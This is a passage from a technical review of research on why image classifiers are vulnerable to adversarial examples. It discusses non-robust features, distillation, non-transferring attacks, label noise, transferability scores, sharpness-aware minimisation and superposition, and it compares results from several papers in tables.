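Here a is the list of pixel weights that defines the feature, and ε is the size of the perturbation. The numerator ‖a‖* is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the weighted sum of pixels, and the denominator ‖a‖_Σ is how much that sum typically varies between images. A feature is fragile when it varies little between natural images but an adversarial perturbation can change it a lot.

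Goh looked for useful, non-robust features among the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs, and found none. Finely detailed patterns were non-robust but also less useful. Combining many of these weak patterns produced a useful, non-robust feature, as in the task with a hundred weak inputs. But so did mixing one useful, robust feature with one useless, non-robust one.

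Suppose a score for an animal's ears is ±1 and matches the label 95% of the time. A combined feature adds to this score 20 times the brightness of a faint speck, which varies by about 0.01 between images and is unrelated to the animal. The combined feature has a usefulness of 0.88, but an attacker who can change the speck's brightness by 0.1 can lower this to about −1.1 without changing the ears. The combined feature therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though the part the attacker changed does not help predict the label.

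The definition alone therefore can't establish that attacks change something predictive, but the shifted-target experiment can, as both Goh and Engstrom and colleagues point out. If attacks worked only through specks, the ears in that set would still belong to the original animal and would predict the wrong label. On test images, the specks wouldn't help and the ears would mislead the classifier, so accuracy should fall below chance.

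### Is it distillation?

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that classifiers can learn from mislabelled images even when the images are unperturbed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, to 63.1% test accuracy, then used it to relabel the 50,000 training images and discarded every image it labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 images reached 49.7% test accuracy. In another experiment, Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing as digits, so a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained only on these pictures and labels correctly recognised 91% of real digits.

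Wallace describes these results as model distillation, in which one network learns to copy another from its outputs, with training on adversarial examples as a special case. Engstrom and colleagues accept this description but argue that the copying passes on features. A half-trained model might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so mislabel a horse standing on grass. A new network trained on that mistake will learn to associate green with frogs, which is often correct. If the original model's features did not generalise to new images, a copy would not do well on them either.

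Wallace's experiments also differ from the shifted-target set because their labels came from the original model and so carried information about it. In the shifted-target set, a fixed rule determines every label, so the original model can influence the new network only through the perturbations. Distillation may be a fair name for this, but it still requires the perturbations to contain features that predict the label.

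One of Wallace's examples shows why the test images must be new. Wallace gave 32 random points random labels, trained a small network to memorise them, and trained a second network on adversarial versions of the points, with wrong labels. The second network recovered 23 of the 32 original labels, although they followed no pattern. A network trained on adversarial examples can evidently learn another network's memorised answers as well as general features, but those answers would not help it classify test images that neither network has seen.

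### Why learning from perturbations works

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, derived the effect mathematically for a simple case. They consider two classes and a network with one hidden layer, trained on images x₁, …, x_N that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that no two of them are strongly correlated. After long training, the network classifies an image z by the sign of

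F(z) = Σ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩

where ⟨xₙ, z⟩ measures how similar z is to training image xₙ, and each λₙ is a positive weight. The quickest way to raise F is to add Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ to the image, which is the weighted sum of all the +1 images minus that of all the −1 images. An attack towards class +1 adds a faint copy of this pattern, and an attack towards −1 subtracts it.

A new network trained on the perturbed images, with target labels tₙ and its own weights λ′ₙ, then classifies by the sign of

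G(z) = Σ λ′ₙ tₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩ / Σ λ′ₙ + ε · F(z) / ‖Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ‖

The first term comes from the mislabelled images and the second from the perturbations. With random labels, the images' contributions mostly cancel out, while the perturbations all reinforce the same pattern. For a test image that is weakly correlated with all N training images, the image term shrinks as 1/N and the perturbation term only as 1/√N. With enough training images, the perturbation term determines the new network's prediction, and the new network agrees with the original except on test images that closely resemble a few training images.

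The theory explains less about shifted targets. With two classes, shifting the labels means swapping them, so the image term opposes the perturbation term instead of cancelling out. If all the weights are equal, the perturbation term outweighs the image term only when ε is larger than roughly √(d/N), where d is the number of pixel values and each image has length √d. The theorem requires ε to be smaller than this threshold. Kumano and colleagues analyse swapped labels only by also assuming that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features.

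*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes the assumption of orthogonal images. It instead requires a network so wide that its weights hardly change during training. The required width grows as the square of the number of pixel values. A perturbation is again approximately a weighted sum of the training images, but images that resemble the one under attack now have larger weights. The two networks agree on inputs far enough from both decision boundaries, provided that two simple functions approximating the networks have the same sign there. The analysis covers only low-level features because the sum consists of the training images themselves. Deep networks probably also use higher-level features.

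In both papers, the new network copies the original's answers, whether or not they are right. In one experiment in the paper on orthogonal images, the original network was trained on random noise with random labels. New networks trained on perturbations added to fresh noise still assigned up to 99% of the original noise images their random labels. This supports Wallace's description of the process as distillation and is another reason to rely only on accuracy on new images.

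### Later experiments

Other laboratories have reproduced the main result. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated both CIFAR-10 experiments, and Kumano and colleagues tried different kinds of perturbation with another network architecture. The table gives accuracy on unmodified test images, where guessing would give 10%.

| Experiment on CIFAR-10 | Random targets | Shifted targets |
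|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Kumano and colleagues, limited total length | 77.1% | 42.8% |
| Kumano and colleagues, limited change to each pixel | 77.2% | 51.5% |
| Kumano and colleagues, changes to a few pixels only | 54.9% | 16.8% |

The results for shifted targets vary more, as expected when the visible objects point to the wrong answer. Changing only a few pixels was barely enough to overcome the objects' influence. Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to pure noise. A network trained on these noise images classified 27.9% of handwritten digits correctly, but on CIFAR-10 photographs it did no better than guessing. They suggest noise may differ too much from photographs for a network to learn features that work on both.

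*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* extended the random-target experiment to five datasets of small medical images, including X-rays, CT scans and ultrasound. Classifiers trained on perturbations reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) of 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. The paper attributes this to non-robust features alone. That conclusion is too strong because Goh's leakage can occur with random targets and the study had no shifted-target set.

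Its comparison with adversarially trained models suggests that non-robust features also matter in normal use. On the tissue slides, a standard model reached 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. On retinal scans, the figures were 82.90% and 72.60%. Adversarial training can also lower performance in other ways, so the loss of non-robust features may not explain the whole difference.

### Removing non-robust features from the data

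Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, a "robustified" training set that keeps mainly robust features. They took an adversarially trained model and recorded the values in its penultimate layer, from which it computes its answer. Call these values g(x) for an image x. For each x, they started from a different, randomly chosen training image and adjusted its pixels for 1,000 steps to minimise

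‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖

They then gave the new image x_r the label of x. Only the features that the robust model uses should now predict the label, because any others come from the starting image, whose class was unrelated to x. This assumes that the adjustment changes only the features that the robust model uses.

As a control, they made a second set in the same way from a standard model's penultimate layer. The table compares standard training on each set with standard and adversarial training on the original images. The original experiment limited the length of the attack's perturbation, while the replication limited the change to each pixel.

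| Training | Original: clean | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 | Replication: clean | 3/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary, on the robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, on the control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

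Changing the training data alone made a classifier more robust. Engstrom and colleagues take this as a counterexample to the idea that some part of standard training, such as the architecture or the optimiser, makes a network vulnerable whatever data it learns from. But the protection was limited to small perturbations. Training on the robustified set gave almost no protection against a change of 8/255 to every pixel value, which is a perturbation of length 1.7, more than three times the largest in the original experiment.

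*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* concludes that the gap arose because the classifier had learned non-robust features again, not because robust features are insufficient to make a model robust. Most of the attacks that succeeded at 8/255 also changed the predictions of other networks trained in the same way, which suggests that they used shared features rather than quirks of one network. New images built from this classifier's own penultimate layer resembled their starting images, as images built from a standard model do.

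The paper's explanation is that robust features can consist of many non-robust ones. A robust model's score for ears, for example, might combine many fine edge patterns. An image that reproduces the score may also reproduce the patterns, and ordinary training can use a few of them separately because a dataset does not determine which features a network will compute from it.

This evidence is indirect, and other factors contribute. Under attacks of length 0.25, Ilyas and colleagues' classifier was 77% accurate on the robustified training images, 62% on robustified test images and 48% on ordinary test images. The drop from 77% to 62% comes from ordinary overfitting, and the drop from 62% to 48% comes from the difference between robustified images and real photographs.

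### Predictive features with an unknown cause

The shifted-target results are strong evidence that standard attacks change features that predict the label, but the experiment cannot show why those features predict it. The test images come from the same source as the training images, so a correlation due to a common cause or to how the images were selected will appear in both.

In the example of the photographer with two cameras, an attack that makes a model see a dog in a picture of a cat could add either traces of the dogs' camera or the texture of dog fur. A new classifier trained on either kind of perturbation would do well on test pictures from the same two cameras. In the analysis by Kumano and colleagues, a perturbation is a weighted sum of whole training images, so it can include anything that distinguishes the two classes, whether the animal or the camera. The green background in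 the reply to Wallace is also a non-causal feature that a new network can learn in the same way.

Ilyas and colleagues came closer to a test under changed conditions when they tried their classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images. Accuracy was 55% with random targets and 44% with shifted ones. The features therefore work beyond the original test set, but the new images were collected to resemble the old ones, so many of the same non-causal correlations probably remain.

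The biomedical study tested its classifiers on images altered by noise, blur, compression and similar effects. On most of the datasets, the accuracy of the classifiers trained on perturbations fell to only slightly better than guessing. But blurring an X-ray removes fine detail whether it came from the disease or the scanner. Telling the two apart would require imaging the same patients with a different scanner, which neither study did.

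## Adversarial examples that carry no predictive feature

The shifted-target experiment shows that standard attacks change predictive features, but an attack does not have to. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network while other networks still predict the original class. If these perturbations change no predictive feature, the claim that attacks exploit non-causal features is false for them, whether or not non-robust features are causal.

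### An attack that fools only one network

Suppose PGD changes a picture of a dog so that a network sees an aeroplane. The gradient may make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky, and a new classifier could learn from that tint. To keep such features out, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on CIFAR-10, with the same architecture as the attacked one but different random starting weights. Each step of the attack then lowers two losses at once:

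x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) − α · ( ∇L(f, x(t), target) + averageᵢ ∇L(fᵢ, x(t), y) ) ]

Here f is the attacked network, the fᵢ are the ten others and y is the true class. The first term moves f towards "aeroplane", while the second keeps the others at "dog". A blue tint would lower the first term but raise the second.

Nakkiran tested the examples on a network that was not among the ten and used them to repeat the shifted-target experiment. The table compares the attack with ordinary PGD under two limits on the perturbation.

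| | PGD, 8/255 per pixel | Nakkiran's attack, 8/255 per pixel | PGD, length 2.5 | Nakkiran's attack, length 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Transfer to a new network, same target class | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Classifier trained on the shifted-target set: agreement with true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Same classifier: agreement with shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

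An accuracy of 2.5% is well below chance, as expected if the perturbations contain only specks unrelated to the target class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment and reported accuracies of 7.8% with shifted targets and 11.3% with random ones, both far lower than with ordinary PGD.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that fixing a model's "bugs" will not remove its vulnerability, because attacks can also change features that generalise. Nakkiran agrees that ordinary PGD finds such features.

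How much these examples matter depends on the attack's settings. Engstrom and colleagues point out that their own classifier followed the perturbations more than the visible objects. In Nakkiran's version with a per-pixel limit, by contrast, the classifier trained on ordinary PGD examples agreed with the shifted labels more often than with the true ones. Nakkiran used 10 PGD steps, compared with 100 in the original experiment, and a different kind of limit.

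### Changes that cancel out

A perturbation that does not transfer may still change predictive features if the changes cancel out for other networks. In the task with one strong input and a hundred weak ones, suppose the attacked model gives the first fifty weak inputs a weight of 1.0 and the other fifty a weight of 0.2, while all other models give every weak input the optimal weight of 0.6. An attacker moves the first fifty weak inputs by 0.6 towards the wrong class and the other fifty by 0.6 towards the right one.

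For a typical example, the other models' log-odds stay at 20.94, because the two shifts change them by −18 and +18. The attacked model's log-odds fall by 24, from 20.94 to −3.06, so it misclassifies the example. Nakkiran's attack moves the inputs in exactly these directions when its two terms are equally strong.

Every input that changed in this example predicts the label. Yet a classifier trained on these perturbed examples with swapped labels would classify only about 6% of ordinary examples correctly, because the second fifty inputs now indicate the original class more strongly than before, and the swap gives that class the wrong label. So neither the lack of transfer nor the low accuracy proves that a perturbation left predictive features unchanged.

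Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) offer a similar explanation in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They found that an adversarial example can make two networks predict different wrong classes. With one attack on photographs, this happened about 20% of the time even when the networks had the same architecture and starting weights. They argue that such an example contains features of both wrong classes, which the networks use to different degrees, and that this could largely explain Nakkiran's examples.

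*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports a test that counts against this explanation. Its networks learned from images that were randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured, so the features they use should survive those alterations. The test applied the same alterations to adversarial examples whose pixels had been changed by up to 16/255. The networks still assigned ordinary PGD examples to the target class about 95% of the time. They assigned examples made with Nakkiran's method to the target class only 4% of the time, and to the true class about 86% of the time. If Nakkiran's method worked by changing ordinary features in opposite directions, those changes should have survived too.

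Part of the difference may also come from how far each attack pushes an image past the attacked network's decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes. Ordinary PGD at this strength can push the image far past it. An attack that must also meet conditions on other networks may end much closer to the boundary, where almost any disturbance would undo the attack.

### Black and white squares

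Nakkiran also designed a dataset to show that a network can become fragile when the data contain no non-robust features. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel. The label gives the colour, but 10% of the labels are wrong.

The noise almost disappears when averaged over 3,072 values, so average brightness identifies the colour with near certainty. A linear classifier that uses average brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to reverse its prediction on almost every test image.

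After one pass through the data, the same network had learned the colours and was robust. To fit the wrong labels as well, it had to distinguish mislabelled white squares from correctly labelled ones that differ only in pixel noise, so its output had to change steeply over very small distances.

An attacker has no spurious correlation to exploit here, because only the colour predicts the label of a new image. A change of 0.01 hardly affects the colour. Engstrom and colleagues note that networks trained on such squares stay robust if there is no label noise or overfitting, so the data still contribute to the vulnerability.

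Real datasets also contain wrong labels, and Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found some in both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. In a simplified digit task with deliberately wrong labels, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's internal representation. They also gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. A standard network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, of which 994 had received random labels. Early stopping reduced vulnerability, as it did with the squares.

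But Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that memorised label errors explain only part of the vulnerability of real networks. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) prove that, given enough training data, any classifier that fits randomly corrupted labels perfectly is vulnerable on at least a quarter of inputs. They roughly estimate that this would take about 10⁷⁸⁴ images for handwritten digits. Real networks are vulnerable with far fewer, which Paleka and Sanyal attribute partly to the kinds of functions that networks tend to learn.

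They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as robust as those trained on clean labels, while random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. People tend to mislabel unusual images, so memorising them may affect few other images.

A network can be fragile before it has learned anything. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove that one gradient step on the input usually reverses the output of a two-layer network with random weights. The step is about 1/√d as long as the input, where d is the number of input values, or about 2% for a CIFAR-10 image. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves a similar result, for any distribution of inputs, about deeper random networks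 whose layers get progressively smaller. These networks have learned no correlation with any label, so the attacks cannot depend on one. Neither result covers how much of this fragility remains after training, or the role of superposition, the storage of several features in the same neurons.

### How often ordinary attacks use such flaws

Nakkiran's attack is designed to avoid shared features. To find out how often ordinary PGD does without them, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* compares how other networks respond to an image before and after an attack. For each attacked network, it trains four more in the same way from different random starting weights and averages their class probabilities. If F(x) is this average for the original image and F(x′) the average for the attacked one, the score is

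score = JS(F(x), F(x′)) / ρ

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they diverge. The divisor ρ is the average distance between clean images of the original class and those of the target class. A score near 0 therefore indicates a flaw specific to the attacked network. A score near 1 means that the attack changes the other networks' probabilities about as much as replacing, say, a real cat with a real dog would, which the paper takes as evidence that the attack changed predictive features.

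Suppose the four networks, on average, give clean cats a 95% probability of being cats and clean dogs a 95% probability of being dogs, with no other classes. A perturbation that lowers the probability of "cat" from 95% to 90% scores about 0.10, and one that lowers it to 50% scores about 0.54. These scores assume the usual form of the distance, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A score below 0.10 means that the other networks barely respond, but many examples with higher scores would not fool them either.

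The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10, for a standard network and for one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM looks for parameters at which the loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly.

| Largest change per pixel | Standard: accuracy under attack | Standard: share scoring below 0.10 | SAM: accuracy under attack | SAM: share scoring below 0.10 |
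|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

On the standard network, most successful attacks at 1/255 hardly affected the other networks, while almost all of those at 8/255 affected them. The share of successful attacks that hardly affected the other networks also fell with perturbation size on an adversarially trained network, from 42.8% at 5/255 to 3.5% at 32/255, and on a standard network trained on photographs of house numbers, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

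These shares cover only successful attacks, so they do not measure how common low-scoring examples are among all images. Multiplying each share by the error rate under attack gives a rough estimate for the standard network. Low-scoring examples rise from about a fifth of test images at 1/255 to 38% at 3/255, then fall to 14% at 5/255. The shares also depend on the threshold used to define a low score. At 1/255, only 23.1% of successful attacks scored below 0.01.

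The paper concludes that exploiting a flaw in a single network often takes a smaller perturbation than changing a predictive feature, and that PGD tends to change predictive features once the perturbation limit is large enough. But larger perturbations could raise the score even if attacks of every size changed the same features. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how far images of digits had to move in an adversarial direction before a network classified them differently. The average distance was 1.64, while the boundaries of two networks were only 0.32 apart on average in that direction. A perturbation just long enough to fool the first network may therefore fall short of the second network's boundary, and a slightly longer one in the same direction will cross both. Some low-scoring examples may thus be small changes to features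 that the networks share.

### What sharpness-aware minimisation changes

Adversarial training perturbs the images during training, whereas SAM perturbs the network's weights w:

minimise over w: E[ max over ‖v‖ < r of L(w + v, x, y) ]

The perturbation v can be any change to the weights of size less than r. According to an earlier hypothesis, perturbing the weights helps a network learn more robust features, as adversarial training does.

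*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* finds otherwise. The smallest change per pixel that altered shared features enough to fool the network averaged 0.013, or about 3/255, with or without SAM, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. SAM mainly removed low-scoring examples. At 1/255, by the same rough estimate as before, their share of test images fell from about 22% to 6%, while the share of higher-scoring ones rose from 12% to 15%. The loss also has an unusually sharp minimum around low-scoring examples, which may be why SAM, which penalises sharpness, reduces their number.

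The comparison has a weakness, because the four comparison networks were also trained with SAM. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues found in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* that SAM makes separately trained networks more alike. Of the points tested, two ResNet-18s agreed on 83.7% after ordinary training and 87.2% after SAM training. If the comparison networks resemble the attacked one more closely, scores will rise even if the kinds of perturbation stay the same. This cannot explain the higher accuracy under attack at 1/255, which does not depend on the other networks.

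### Whether shared features are features of the data

The score depends on the assumption that features shared by retrained networks are features of the data. The agreement measured by Somepalli and colleagues gives this assumption some support, but they tested points on planes through three training images, not points reached by attacks. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that, for handwritten digits, distances to the decision boundary varied less between networks trained from different random seeds than between images.

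Networks trained the same way may also share flaws from their architecture or training method. An attack on such a flaw would score near 1 without changing anything that predicts the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that attacks transfer poorly between networks trained with different objectives, such as predicting labels or filling in hidden parts of an image. It concludes that non-robust features are useful only within one type of training. The shifted-target experiment shows that ordinary PGD exploits more than shared flaws, but it does not show that every high-scoring example contains a predictive feature.

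The opposite error is also possible, because an adversarial example can fail to transfer even when it exploits a predictive feature. Tramèr and colleagues added an artificial pattern to pictures of threes and sevens. Two central pixels had opposite signs in every picture of a three and the same sign in every picture of a seven. A quadratic model could use this pattern because it can multiply pixels together, but a linear model could not. Changing the signs of these pixels therefore fooled the quadratic model but not the linear one, although the pattern predicted the label perfectly. Comparing networks with the same architecture makes this error less likely, but random differences in training can still lead one network to rely on a predictive feature that the others do not use. A more direct check would be to train a new classifier only on ordinary PGD examples that score below 0.10 and see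 whether it learns anything about real images.

Despite these uncertainties, the claim that adversarial examples exploit non-causal features can hold for only some of them, and the proportion depends on the attack and the size of the changes it makes. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, nearly all successful PGD examples affect other networks' predictions, whereas examples from Nakkiran's attack almost never transfer under the same limit. With smaller changes, PGD produces some examples that transfer and some that don't.

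## Interference between features stored in the same neurons

The way a network stores features may be another source of flaws. Two neurons can hold three features if each feature corresponds to a direction in their joint activity rather than to a single neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls it superposition when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions must then overlap, and an attacker may be able to exploit the overlap.

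### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose two neurons store features with values a₁, a₂ and a₃ along directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.50, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.50, −0.87)

The activity of the two neurons is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of this activity with the feature's direction. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, so

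reading of feature 1 = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

and likewise for the others. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two are interference. A rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them. But if features 1 and 2 are both present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1.

Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the networks stored only two. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

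An attacker who lowers features 1 and 2 by 0.2 each raises the reading of feature 3 by 0.2 without changing feature 3 itself. The most efficient attack changes the three features in the proportions −0.5, −0.5 and 1. It raises the reading by 1.22 times the length of the perturbation, compared with a factor of 1 if every feature had its own neuron. For n features spread evenly over m dimensions, the factor is √(n/m).

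Interference matters more if the attacker can change every feature, but each only slightly. For example, a layer might store 100 features in 50 dimensions, with a dot product of about 0.1 or −0.1 between any two directions, and ignore readings below 0.3. A single unrelated feature with a value of 1 changes the reading for a target feature by only 0.1, which the layer filters out. But if the attacker changes each of the 99 other features by 0.05, up or down to match the sign of its overlap with the target, the reading rises by 99 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.5, and the layer detects the target feature even though it is absent.

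The arithmetic is similar to that for the hundred weak inputs, but each of those inputs predicted the label. The 99 features here may have no relation to the label, causal or otherwise. They affect the network's answer only because of how it stores them, so this kind of attack doesn't require a non-causal feature in the data.

The two mechanisms can also work together. In the three-feature case, the most efficient attack changes feature 3 itself, and that change accounts for two thirds of the attack's effect. A new classifier trained on such perturbations could still learn the target feature, as the shifted-target experiment requires.

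### Toy models

Elhage and colleagues' networks compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the features' directions, and the biases b can suppress small readings. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity of the features and attacked each network with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension, calculated as the sum of the squared weights divided by m. More data would not remove this vulnerability, because the best network for unlimited sparse data also uses superposition.

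The correlation could also arise because a network that stores more features gives an attacker more genuine features to change. Critics have also objected to the measure because multiplying a layer's weights by a constant changes the number of "features per dimension" but often leaves a classifier's answers the same. That objection does not apply to these networks, which use the same weights to store and read features, so rescaling them would spoil the reconstruction, but it makes the measure unsuitable for most other networks.

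In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the relationship between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using networks that store 100 features in 20 dimensions. They first trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. They could change superposition only by changing the data, which might affect robustness in other ways. They argue that this would make them underestimate the effect, because sparser inputs leave fewer rectifiers active for an attack to use.

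They then trained networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. Some were more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number. Elhage and colleagues had also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the perturbations were 80% as long as the input.

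### Why adversarial training reduces superposition

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. Elimadi tested this with the same kind of network, but multiplied the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6 and those of the other 70, which stood for non-robust features, by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, whereas the standard network dropped none at the two highest levels.

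The design made this outcome likely. The attack was a tenth as long as the average input, or roughly five to seven times the largest value a small feature could take. Dropping the small features also added little to the squared error. The task was reconstruction, so the features had no label to predict, and "non-robust" here means only "small". Elimadi acknowledges that the setting only approximates the features of real classifiers.

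If the proposal is right, it weakens one half of Gorton and Lewis's evidence. The network might be more robust because it no longer uses features that an attacker can easily change, and less superposition could be a by-product of dropping them. The superposition account and the feature account would then describe the same change.

### Similar data, similar geometry

Interference can produce attacks that transfer between networks, unlike the flaws that Nakkiran's attack exploits, which are specific to each network. Features that often occur together would often corrupt each other's readings, so training tends to place them at right angles. Networks that learn from data with the same correlations may therefore arrange their features in the same way. The arrangements can still differ by a rotation, because rotating all the directions together doesn't change their dot products or, therefore,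 the best attack.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an artificial classification task. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so the researchers could recalculate the correct label after an attack. The network compresses the evidence into m dimensions before scoring the k classes.

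With seven classes in two dimensions, attacks transferred between separately trained networks 5% of the time when the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated and 33% of the time when classes were correlated in pairs. Transfer reached 98% when the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together, which forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues also derived the best perturbation for turning class s into class t:

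δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

where Wₑ maps the input to the m dimensions and wₜ and wₛ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. PGD's perturbations closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). But the formula is simply the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so PGD should match it in any linear network, with or without superposition.

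The better evidence comes from varying the number of classes per dimension. With one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed the network's answer without changing the correct label. In two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 75.8% with four, 31.0% with six and 11.1% with eight. An independent replication found the same trend, with somewhat different numbers.

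### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used only the class directions to predict how an attack, such as one that turns a truck into a car, would affect the scores of the other classes. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, with attacks that change each pixel by at most 2/255. Overlap is the average absolute value of the cosine between two class directions.

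| Width of the narrow layer | Overlap | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations partly result from the design. When all ten scores depend on the same two numbers, an attack on one class has to change the other classes' scores. But a similar pattern appeared without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

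The last column is harder to reconcile with the account. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the overlap to a fifth, but accuracy under attack hardly improved, and as a share of clean accuracy it fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues cite the flat figures as evidence that low capacity does not explain the vulnerability. The figures also suggest that interference between classes in the last layers was not the main cause, though features in earlier layers could still interfere. The paper concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

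The explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks may also have limits. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pretrained on millions of images, the arrangement of the classes varied randomly between training runs, so shared geometry in the final layers could not explain transfer between those networks.

Researchers have to estimate superposition in earlier layers indirectly, because they do not know which features a real network stores. They usually train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activity from a few directions at a time, chosen from a large learned set. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 image classifiers that had been adversarially trained at different strengths. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust classifiers more accurately when allowed the same number of active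 directions. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition, and say they know of no other change that could have lowered the error.

A layer that activates 16 features at once, each with its own neuron, has no superposition, but an autoencoder limited to eight directions will reconstruct its activations poorly. Adversarial training could therefore lower the reconstruction error by reducing the number of features active at once, even if their directions overlapped as much as before.

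Gorton and Lewis also counted the active autoencoder features on clean and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. Interference should activate many features, but an attack that adds many genuine features of another class might do the same.

In the ResNet18 experiments, Gorton and Lewis changed robustness and observed how their estimate of superposition responded, but they had no way to change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness.

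### When robustness comes with more features

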